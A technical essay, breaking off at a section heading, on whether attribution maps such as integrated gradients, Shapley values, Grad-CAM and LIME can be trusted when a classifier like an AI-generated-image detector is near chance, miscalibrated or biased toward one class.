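# Whether explanations can be trusted when a classifier is near chance or favours one class

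## The question and the measurements behind it

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as genuine or fake, healthy or diseased. An attribution method scores each feature of a single input by how much it affected a chosen output of a trained classifier. For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the scores are drawn over the picture as a saliency map, usually a heat map with the influential regions in red. Engineers use these maps to find out what a model responds to. Other people take the highlighted regions to show something in the picture itself, such as a badly drawn hand or a shadow on a lung. It is unclear how useful a map is for either purpose when the classifier can barely tell the classes apart, gives nearly everything the same label, or has confidence scores that do not match its accuracy.

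### A detector that flags half of all photographs

Take a detector of AI-generated images that labels 95% of fakes correctly and 52% of genuine photographs correctly. On 100 images of each kind it produces this table:

| | Labelled "fake" | Labelled "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fakes | 95 | 5 |
| 100 genuine images | 48 | 52 |

The detector gets 147 of the 200 right, a pooled accuracy of 73.5%. On a test set of 900 fakes and 100 genuine images, the same detector would get 855 + 52 = 907 of 1,000 right, or 90.7%, without having improved. A rule that always answered "fake" would score 90% on that set.

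The detector's predictions are less reliable than either figure suggests. On the balanced set, it labels 143 images "fake", and 95 of those labels are correct, about 66%. If only one image in ten were fake, about 18% of its "fake" predictions would be correct. Whatever the proportion of fake images, a "fake" prediction multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 0.95/0.48, or roughly two.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a detector, FakeVLM, a vision-language model specialised in spotting forgeries, on images from the social network X. It caught 94.9% of the fakes but also flagged 47.3% of the photographs as fake. Because the collection has 1,354 fakes and only 427 photographs, pooled accuracy works out at about 85%, while balanced accuracy (the plain average of the two class accuracies) is 73.8%. Detectors can also favour the genuine class. In *TextFake* (2026),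 a benchmark of text-heavy images, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview labelled 93.5% of genuine images correctly but only 55.1% of fakes.

Skewed test sets are common in this field, so the "always fake" rule can match or beat detectors on accuracy. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) compared detectors with that rule on political deepfakes, and only one detector was more accurate.

### Two meanings of "real"

In a real-or-fake task, "real" means the class of photographs that no generator has touched. In discussions of deployment, "real inputs" means whatever people feed the model, including fakes, as opposed to its training data. Calling the class "genuine" and the deployment inputs "inputs in use" is safer, because a detector can perform well on one and badly on the other.

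Yu and colleagues trained a baseline detector, PE-518, that averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight existing benchmarks. They then tested it on 600 AI-made or edited images that had circulated publicly, many of them as evidence for news claims, and on 638 photographs of similar subjects. It falsely flagged 1.7% of the photographs but caught just 22.8% of the fakes. A developer looking only at the benchmarks would have had no warning of this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) described this problem in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they wrote that accuracy on validation data may not correspond to performance "in the wild".

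Error rates can also vary within the genuine class. Trinh and Liu (2021), in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, audited a detector with excellent overall figures and found that it flagged 7.7% of genuine male faces and 14.0% of genuine female faces as fake. They suspected the cause was the training data, which taught the model to recognise the artefacts of fakes but did not determine how it treated faces without them. A figure like 52% on genuine images may therefore average over groups that the detector treats differently.

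### Four conditions behind one accuracy figure

A detector usually outputs a fake score between 0 and 1, and a threshold, 0.5 by default, turns the score into a label. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores above a randomly chosen genuine image. An AUC of 1 means every fake scores above every genuine image, 0.5 means neither class tends to score higher, and anything clearly below 0.5 means genuine images tend to score higher than fakes. Four fakes and four genuine images form 16 fake-genuine pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the fake scores higher.

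| Condition | Scores of four fakes | Scores of four genuine images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.65, 0.60 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Inverted ranking | 0.85, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 2/16 ≈ 0.13 |
| Good ranking, badly placed threshold | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 |

Every row contains the same eight numbers and, at a threshold of 0.5, gives the same confusion matrix, with four fakes right and four genuine images wrong. Accuracy is 50% in all three cases, and would be 90% if nine tenths of the images were fake. The remedies differ, though. With the good ranking, moving the threshold to 0.68 gets seven of the eight right. With no ranking, no threshold gets more than five right. With the inverted ranking, one could swap the labels if there were reason to believe the inversion would persist on the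 next batch.

Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, found all three conditions among 36 detectors tested on the same 79 fakes and 21 genuine images. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a detector, labelled none of the genuine images correctly and had an AUC of 0.47. TruthScan, a commercial service, had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only 35% of the fakes, with no false alarms. GLM-5.2 nevertheless had higher pooled accuracy than TruthScan, 71% to 49%. One open-source detector had an AUC of 0.17.

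With only 21 genuine images, some of this could be luck. Random guessing on a set that size would give AUCs that vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so 0.47 is indistinguishable from guessing, but 0.17 is too low for guessing to be a likely explanation.

How much accuracy a better threshold can recover depends on how well the classifier's scores rank one class above the other. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, added a single constant to each detector's logit (the raw score before the model converts it to a probability) and chose the constant from 100 labelled images. This raised the average accuracy of a detector called RINE on the GenImage benchmark from 81.8% to 97.9%. The accuracy of another detector, FreDect, stayed below 50% on five of the 16 generators in a different benchmark,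 presumably because its scores gave no usable ranking.

Whether a detector is near chance or favours one class depends on its inputs as well as the detector itself. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 97% for the detector RINE on GenImage and 44% on difficult images after compression, blurring and similar processing.

The two percentages for the detector in the worked example are compatible with a wide range of AUCs. Pairs with the fake above the threshold and the genuine image below it are certainly in the right order, and they make up 0.95 × 0.52 = 49% of all pairs. Pairs certainly in the wrong order make up 0.05 × 0.48 = 2%. The rest could be in either order, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.98, and the detector might need only a new threshold or might be nearly useless for ranking images.

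A detector's confidence can be miscalibrated even when its threshold is in the right place. A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the images given a fake probability of 0.8 should be fake.

| Stated fake probability | Images | Actually fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 30 |

The classifier's accuracy is 70% and its AUC is 0.70, but anyone who trusts its stated 95% will be wrong 30% of the time, six times the expected 5%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this gap by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the absolute difference between mean stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of images in each bin. Here the ECE is ½·|0.95 − 0.70| + ½·|0.05 − 0.30| = 0.25. Replacing 0.95 with 0.70 and 0.05 with 0.30 would reduce it to zero without changing any predicted labels.

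Good calibration doesn't imply skill. A model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a balanced set has perfect calibration and no ranking whatever.

The ECE also depends, sometimes heavily, on how the analyst draws the bins. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, traced some of his earlier findings to a sorting artefact. Software that makes bins of equal size has to split tied scores. If it keeps them in file order and the file lists all the genuine images first, a model that always predicts 0.5 will have some bins containing only genuine images and others containing only fakes. The software then reports an ECE of about 0.5 for a model whose true ECE is zero. The artefact mostly affects weak detectors, because recalibrating them tends to flatten their scores into ties.

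### Which output each method explains

Every attribution method explains an output f_c(x), the model's score for class c on input x. The analyst chooses the class and whether to use the logit or the probability. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, fixed the class as "fake" for every test image. Even when the detector labels an image genuine, the attribution map shows what pushed the score towards "fake", which a casual reader would not assume.

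**Gradients and integrated gradients.** The plain gradient map gives pixel i the score ∂f_c/∂x_i, the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. The output is the logit or the class probability, as Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, note. A gradient only describes very small changes, and a pixel can matter a great deal while its gradient at that point is close to zero. Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a baseline x′, often a black image, and adding up the gradients along the straight path to x:

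IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The scores sum to f_c(x) − f_c(x′), so the map explains the difference in output between the image and the baseline. Choosing a different baseline can change the map.

**Grad-CAM** uses a late convolutional layer, where each channel A^k is a coarse grid of how strongly a learned pattern appears at each location. It averages the gradient of f_c, normally the logit of the chosen class, over each channel to get a weight w_k. It then computes the weighted sum Σ w_k A^k, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map therefore shows only what supports the class, and it is blurry because the grid may have only a few cells per side.

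**Occlusion and RISE.** Both methods explain the probability of a chosen class. Occlusion slides a grey patch across the image and records how far that probability drops at each position. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks, runs the model on each masked copy, and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that left it visible. Neither method needs access to the model's internals, so both work on a commercial service that returns only a score.

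Ribeiro and colleagues proposed **LIME** in 2016. It divides an image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and queries the model f for the probability of a class on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model g with few terms to these outputs by minimising L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g). The loss L is the squared error of g against f, weighted by π_x to favour copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights of g are the explanation, and each class has a separate one. Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local fidelity, meaning that g should match f near this input but may be wrong elsewhere.

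**Shapley values.** These come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features, feature i receives

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words, it is the average change from adding feature i, over every order in which the features could arrive. The scores sum to the output with all features present minus the output with none. That output can be a probability or a logit, depending on the analyst's choice. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ model outputs, so software estimates the values by sampling, and it also has to decide what an "absent" feature looks like.

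### Deletion tests

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model responds to, whether or not the model is right. It differs from plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. A map centred on a face looks plausible even if the detector reacts to the picture's border.

The usual measure of faithfulness is a deletion test. Researchers rank the pixels by attribution score, replace the top few per cent with a neutral value, run the model again and repeat. If the map is faithful, the output should fall faster than it does when pixels are removed in random order. The area under the resulting curve gives one number for each map. Insertion tests start with a blank image and restore pixels until it is complete. Nielsen and colleagues ran both tests on 5,000 small photographs, in steps of 5% and with the average colour as the neutral value, and got contradictory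 results about which methods did well. They blame the replacement of pixels, because a picture full of flat patches resembles nothing in the training data and a drop in output may therefore reflect the damage as much as the importance of the missing pixels.

The choice of curve also matters for weak classifiers. Nielsen and colleagues plotted accuracy, but a detector at 50% on a balanced two-class task has almost no accuracy to lose, so its curve would stay flat however well the map identified the pixels that drive the model. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by including only correct predictions. Plotting the fake score also avoids it, because the score doesn't depend on the true label, but scores from very confident models can saturate. Biswas found that this confounded the standard deletion test on his detectors. If removing a patch lowers the logit by 4, the score falls from 0.73 to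 0.05 for a detector that started at a logit of 1, but only from 0.9999 to 0.993 for one that started at 9.

### Three questions about one map

Suppose the detector in the worked example labels a genuine photograph of a street as fake, with a fake score of 0.97. A Grad-CAM map highlights only a patch of sky where file compression has left faint square blocks. Replacing that patch with its average colour lowers the score to 0.30, while replacing other patches of the same size leaves it near 0.95.

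*Is the map true to the model?* As far as a deletion test can establish, yes. The detector responded to that patch of sky.

The heat map is hardly evidence about the photograph. In the balanced test, this detector flags 143 images, of which 95 are fake and 48 are genuine, so its verdict alone moves the odds that an image is fake from even to about two to one. Here the verdict is wrong, and the map cannot correct it because the method never uses the true label. The map for a flagged genuine image can be just as crisp as the map for a fake.

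Whether the map helps depends on the reader's task. A fact-checker deciding whether to publish the photograph now has a specific but mistaken reason to distrust it, and might have done better without the map. An engineer who finds the same blocks highlighted in thirty false alarms has learned that the detector reacts to compression, and knows what to change in the training data.

Ribeiro and colleagues draw a similar distinction between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. In their example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have no connection to religion. The explanation gave a good reason not to deploy the classifier, even though it was of little use for understanding what a post was about.

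## What attribution methods compute when the prediction is wrong

The map in the street example could not correct the detector's wrong prediction because the method never used the true label. Attribution methods in general do not use it, so they explain a wrong prediction in the same way as a right one.

### The argument from completeness

1. An attribution depends only on the model, the input, the output chosen for explanation and the method's settings, such as its baseline.
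2. In methods that satisfy an axiom called completeness, the scores add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x′), the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.
3. The true class of the input appears nowhere in (1) or (2).
4. Changing the true class, with the model and the image held fixed, would therefore leave the map unchanged.
5. So a map of a misclassified image reflects the model's prediction and not the evidence in the image about its class.

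Premise 1 is a matter of definition. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, defines an attribution as a list of scores that depends on a network, an input and a baseline. It also requires that two networks with equal outputs on every input get equal attributions. A network's training history and accuracy can therefore affect the attribution only through the function that the network computes.

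Completeness fixes the sum of the scores. If a detector gives a genuine photograph a fake score of 0.97 and a black image 0.02, the integrated-gradients scores for the photograph must add up to 0.95, and none of that total is set aside as error. Shapley values also satisfy completeness. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proves that only one set of scores satisfies completeness (under the name "local accuracy") and two further conditions, and none of the three conditions refers to a true class. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM, RISE and LIME do not satisfy completeness in general, but premises 1 and 3 apply to them too and are enough for step 4.

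Two attribution methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while Shapley values assign ½ to each. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and knowing the true class would not help anyone choose between them.

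Step 5 goes slightly beyond what the premises support. Labels shaped the model during training, so if a detector has learned what distinguishes fakes, its maps will tend to highlight those features. A map also contains more information than the score, since two photographs can both score 0.97 for different reasons. In the conference version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju et al. (2017) report that untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by their maps even when both made identical predictions. The premises do show that a map's only sources of information about the true class are the image and the model. A reader can use the map to spot an error only if they know something the model has not learned.

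Ribeiro and colleagues show that an explanation depends on which class the analyst picks. For a picture of an acoustic guitar, Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". LIME produced a separate explanation for each class, and the one for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. This explanation may well faithfully show why the network gave the wrong answer, but a fretboard is not evidence that a guitar is electric.

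### A class bias that no feature carries

Completeness has an awkward consequence for classifiers that favour one class. Take a classifier with two features and the logit

2·x₁ − x₂ + b,

where b is a constant and a positive logit means "fake". The input is (1, 1.5) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here: x₁ contributes 2 × 1 = +2 and x₂ contributes −1.5. The total of 0.5 is the logit at the input, 0.5 + b, minus the logit at the baseline, b. The constant cancels.

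| b | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Fake probability | Fake probability with x₁ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −1.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 3 | +2 | −1.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| −3 | +2 | −1.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The three classifiers have the same explanation but very different outputs. At b = 3 the explanation is also misleading. It attributes the "fake" label to x₁, but setting x₁ to zero only lowers the probability of "fake" to 0.82, which doesn't change the label. The constant contributes 3 of the logit's 3.5, and the classifier would give the blank input (0, 0) a 0.95 probability of being fake. At b = −3 the label is "genuine", although the two features together push towards "fake".

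Explaining the probability instead of the logit helps only partly. The integrated-gradients scores are then +0.49 and −0.37 at b = 0, and +0.07 and −0.05 at b = 3, where the probability has little room left to rise. The scores are smaller at b = 3 but in the same proportion, so a picture that shows only relative size would look the same. The constant also drops out of plain gradients and Grad-CAM when they are computed from the logit, because its derivative is zero.

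In a deep network, a class bias may not be contained in a single constant. The network's entire output for the baseline, f_c(x′), cancels, so the choice of baseline determines whether the scores show the bias. Suppose we replace the constant in the b = 3 classifier with a third feature that has weight 3 and equals 1 in every image. The predictions on actual images stay exactly the same. With a baseline of zero, the third feature gets a score of +3, the largest of all. With the average image as the baseline, it gets 3 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the scores again don't show the bias.

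Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline scores near zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the output itself. In a two-class task this can hold for only one class at a time, since the two probabilities add up to 1. The check is still worth making, because a detector that gives a black image a 0.95 probability of being fake may also give most photographs a high score. However, a black image is an unusual input, so its score may not be typical.

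### Where Shapley values put the bias

Shapley explanations record the missing quantity as the base value, which is the model's output when no features are present. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states the condition that the base value plus all the scores equals the prediction. In practice the base value is usually the average prediction over some reference set. *mSHAP* (2021) describes that average as the model's bias term and the Shapley values as explaining how far a prediction departs from it. For a linear model βx + b with average feature values μ, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the score of feature i as β_i(x_i − μ_i). The constant b is part of the base value and appears in none of the scores.

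The detector that flags 95% of fakes and 48% of genuine images can have a large base value. If "fake" counts as 1 and "genuine" as 0, its average output on a balanced reference set is 0.715, so the scores of a flagged image add up to 1 − 0.715 = 0.285. If nine tenths of the reference set are fakes, the average is 0.903, and the scores of the same image add up to only 0.097. For a rule that always answers "fake", every score is correctly zero, because nothing in the image affects the output.

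Bar charts of Shapley values often print the base value next to the bars, but no pixel in a heat map represents it. The heat map of a flagged photograph shows how the photograph differs from the average input, but not that the average output was already well on the "fake" side. Averaging integrated gradients over many baselines also omits this information, because the scores then add up to the output minus the mean output for the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out.

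### Rescaling each map to its own range

Heat-map software makes this worse. Attribution scores vary widely in size, so plotting code commonly stretches each map to fill the colour range, replacing every score s with (s − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest scores in that map. The example below gives the scores of four patches for a competent detector, which assigns a fake probability of 0.50 to the baseline and 0.90 to the image, and for a nearly constant detector, which assigns them 0.9500 and 0.9504.

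| Patch | Competent detector | Nearly constant detector | Either one, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | +0.0004 | 1.0 |
| B | +0.10 | +0.0001 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | −0.10 | −0.0001 | 0 |

The two heat maps are identical, although one detector's output moved a thousand times as far as the other's. This does not depend on the numbers chosen. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear in the model, so if one model's output is a times another's plus a constant, its scores are a times as large and the constant drops out. For positive a, rescaling then removes a as well. (Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number, is equally invisible in a rescaled map of a logit.)

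A classifier near chance is rarely a scaled-down version of a competent one, so its attribution map usually highlights different parts of the input. Rescaling still gives the map's brightest patch the same deep red as a competent classifier's, unless the classifier gives the same output for every input, in which case the map is blank.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. Rescaling discards both. Patch C had no effect on either detector but still gets a value of 0.2 after rescaling, and in another map a patch with no effect could get 0.7. The remedy is to use one colour scale for all maps, centred on zero, and to print the outputs for the image and the baseline beside the picture. Even then, readers should not expect to infer a model's accuracy from its maps.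 *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) concluded from a series of experiments that the maps do not provide enough information to explain that accuracy.

### What Grad-CAM leaves out

Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero before the map is rescaled, which can make the map very misleading for a classifier that favours one class. Suppose b stays at 3 in the example above and the input changes to (0.01, 1.5). The contributions are now +0.02 and −1.5, which together strongly favour "genuine", but the fake probability is still 0.82. A map that drops the negative score and rescales the rest will show x₁ at full brightness. The viewer sees a fairly confident "fake" label and one red region, even though the input's contributions were almost entirely against that label.

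*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes how to map the evidence against the chosen class, which the ordinary map omits. Reversing the sign of the gradients highlights the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in that class. The paper calls this a counterfactual explanation. For a detector with a single logit, it is the same as the ordinary Grad-CAM map for the other class, so it takes very little extra computation. The two maps need a common colour scale, or rescaling will again hide which one is stronger. LIME pictures can also omit evidence against the class, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to display only the superpixels with positive weight for it.

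### When an explanation supports a claim about the data

Many people compute attributions to learn about the world, for example which genes affect a disease or what reveals that a face was generated. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call this aim scientific inference and distinguish it from model audit, which studies the model itself. They observe that researchers know their analyses describe a model, yet often imply that the effects extend to the world.

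Chen and colleagues make a similar-sounding distinction between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". They differ in how a Shapley value treats absent features. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the present features, so a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero. The observational version fills them in with values that normally accompany the present ones, which spreads credit among correlated features. For the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), with standardised features, the interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation 0.8 and x₁ is independent of both, the observational scores are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

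Interventional and observational scores each did better at one of the two tasks that Chen and colleagues tried. On data from a lending site, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. This lowered the predicted log odds of default much more when the ranking came from interventional scores. An applicant who wants a loan from this particular model would care about that reduction. For the second task, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a sparse linear model. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes.

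"True to the data" is an unfortunate name if the model may be wrong. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says the phrase describes how the model would behave when the correlations in the input data hold. Both versions average the model's output, and neither uses a label. In the gene experiment, both rankings beat a random order only because the fitted model had learned something about the response. If that model had random coefficients, the observational scores would spread meaningless credit over correlated genes.

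Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, to the process that generates the data, deal with this problem directly. A partial dependence (PD) plot shows a model's average prediction as one feature varies. They define the correct plot as the one that the true function f would produce, where f(x) is the expected outcome given x (in a two-class task, the true probability of the class). A trained model f̂ gives a plot that differs from it, and over repeated training runs the expected squared error is

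E[(PD_f(x) − PD_f̂(x))²] = (PD_f(x) − E[PD_f̂(x)])² + Var[PD_f̂(x)].

The squared term on the right is the bias, the systematic gap between what this kind of training produces and the truth. The variance measures how much the plot changes from one training set to the next. Computing the average from a finite sample adds a third error, which a larger sample reduces. The same reasoning applies to any summary g of the best possible predictor m. Part of the error then depends on the distance between g(m) and g(m̂), where m̂ is the trained model, and this part tends to grow as m̂ gets further from m. Running the explanation method for longer does not reduce it.

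A classifier that favours one class can still have the correct slope on the logit scale. Suppose the true probability of "fake" rises from 0.3 to 0.7 as some feature increases, and that training adds 3 to every logit. The model's probability then rises from 0.90 to 0.98, so a rise of 40 percentage points shrinks to 8. The squared bias is about 0.36 at the low end and 0.08 at the high end. The slope in logits is unchanged, so one could still learn from this model that the feature raises the probability of "fake", and by how much in log odds. If a classifier cannot rank the two classes, its slope may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

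Molnar and colleagues call the absence of bias in training a critical assumption that is hard to test. Retraining helps only with the variance. When they fitted a random forest to 918 heart-disease records, a single fit ranked cholesterol among the three most important features. Averaging over 15 refits replaced cholesterol with the patient's sex, and the confidence intervals for all but two features included zero. Those refits could not have revealed a bias that all 15 forests shared. A training procedure that always favours "fake" could give narrow confidence intervals around the wrong curve.

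Permutation feature importance is useful by way of contrast, because it does use the true labels. It measures how much a model's loss rises when one feature is replaced with randomly drawn values. For squared loss, with replacement values that respect the other features, Molnar and colleagues prove that

PFI_f − PFI_f̂ = 2·E[Var(f) − Cov(f, f̂)],

where the variance and covariance are over the replaced feature with the others held fixed. Since PFI_f is itself 2·E[Var(f)], the importance of a feature in the trained model reduces to 2·E[Cov(f, f̂)]. If the model's output does not vary with the true probability at all, this is zero, and if the output varies in the opposite direction, it is negative. Importance falls away along with the model's skill, as anyone drawing conclusions about the data would want. The price is that it needs labelled data and describes the feature over a whole dataset,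 so it cannot explain the verdict on one photograph.

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore require a model to predict well before scientists draw inferences from it. In their example, a researcher fits a straight line to school grades and finds that one more point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics (95% interval 0.63 to 0.91). She may treat the slope as a fact about pupils only if the model is highly predictive and its parts correspond to parts of what it describes. The weights of a neural network have no such correspondence, so she would have to analyse the network as a whole.

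Low error on labels alone isn't enough, either. If every image in a collection is more likely fake than not, a rule that always answers "fake" makes the fewest errors, but explaining that rule doesn't show which images are more likely to be fake than others. Methods for putting error bars on such inferences are also unfinished. In their guide to feature importance methods, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2025) list full statistical inference from black-box models as a direction for future research.

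### Maps of errors as diagnoses

An obvious objection to this argument is that an attribution map for a wrong prediction should reflect the mistake. An engineer who wants to know why a detector flagged a genuine photograph has no use for a map of what makes the photograph genuine. On this view, step 5 describes a desirable property of the map.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow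 labelled "husky". The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures again with LIME explanations, and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanation of the misclassified husky highlighted the snow, which correctly diagnosed the classifier's error but gave no evidence about the animal. Twelve students had thought of the snow before seeing any explanation, and 25 did afterwards. The experiment is small and has no comparison group, so some of the increase may come from asking the same people the same questions twice. Still, the increase is large, and the students who changed their minds were right to do so.

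A less artificial example is the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on 819 web pages about each of the two subjects, and it got 57.3% right, not far above chance. A version trained on cleaned-up posts got 69.0%. On held-out newsgroup posts, however, the original scored 94.0% and the cleaned version 88.6%, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant deploying the wrong one. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers on a handful of posts mostly picked the better one. The explanations were therefore still useful for choosing between the classifiers, despite low accuracy on the web pages.

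I take this reply to be right as far as it goes.

 

It works in these two cases because something in the input caused the error, and because people already knew that snow doesn't show that an animal is a wolf, or a header that its writer is an atheist. When the cause is a class bias such as b = 3, an error map points to the wrong repair. An engineer who sees x₁ highlighted in a false alarm might retrain the classifier to ignore it, but the classifier would still give the input a 0.82 probability of being fake. The right repair is to move the threshold, and the evidence for that is in the base value.

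If a near-chance classifier's errors have no common cause, a map may accurately show what produced one error, but fixing what it highlights will not prevent the next. One error map is therefore weak grounds for a repair. A map may also look odd for reasons unrelated to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or from side effects of altering the image.

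### Which uses survive

Attributions can explain a decision to the person it affects, however accurate the model is. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, the entries that moved its score are the reasons for the refusal, even if the model is barely better than chance. The bank should also tell the applicant the base value, because a model that refuses nearly everyone would probably have refused them whatever they entered on the form.

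Attribution maps are also still useful for debugging if the engineer has labelled examples and looks at many errors together. They can still be used to compare two models if the maps share a colour scale. These uses depend on the maps being faithful, which has to be measured for weak detectors.

Because of step 4, an attribution map cannot be used to check a single verdict. If the map of a flagged photograph highlights a hand with six fingers, a fact-checker has learned something, but the evidence is the hand, and it would be just as good if a colleague had pointed it out.

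Attribution maps can help show what distinguishes fakes from genuine images only if the detector ranks those images well. If the ranking is good but the threshold is badly placed, the direction of an effect may still be trustworthy even though the stated probabilities are not. If the AUC on those images is near 0.5, the highlighted features describe what the detector responds to, but give no reason to believe that generated images have those features more often than photographs do.

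## Experiments on untrained models and models trained on random labels

An untrained neural network has random weights, and its outputs have no systematic relation to the true classes. Researchers can also overwrite a trained network's weights with random numbers, or train a network on shuffled labels so that nothing it learns applies to new images. All of these models are at chance on new inputs by construction, so there is no need to estimate an AUC from a small test set or check whether a different threshold would help. If such a model's attribution map still looks convincing, the cause must be something other than what the model learned about the classes.

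### Overwriting the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution methods depend on a model's weights. They computed a map from a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random ones, computed the map again, and measured how similar the two maps were. The map should change, because an engineer can't debug a model with a method that doesn't depend on its weights.

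The experiments used Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection and has the right category among its top five guesses 93.9% of the time. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on pictures of clothing. The main version of the test overwrote the layer nearest the output first and worked down towards the pixels, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. A second version overwrote one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

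Besides plain gradients, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, they tested several related methods:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient, but at every ReLU (a unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero) it also sets negative gradients to zero. The result is a much cleaner picture.
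- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

The main similarity measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels when sorted by score. It is 1 if the two orders agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. They also compared the maps as pictures with two further measures, one based on local patterns of brightness and contrast (SSIM) and the other on the direction of edges in each part of the image (HOG). To check the scale, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

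Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed once the weights were random. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed on any network, however many layers were random. For example, guided backpropagation was applied to an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones, and its maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

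For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation of signed values with the trained model's maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. The shape of the bird in the example photograph was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

### Shuffling the labels

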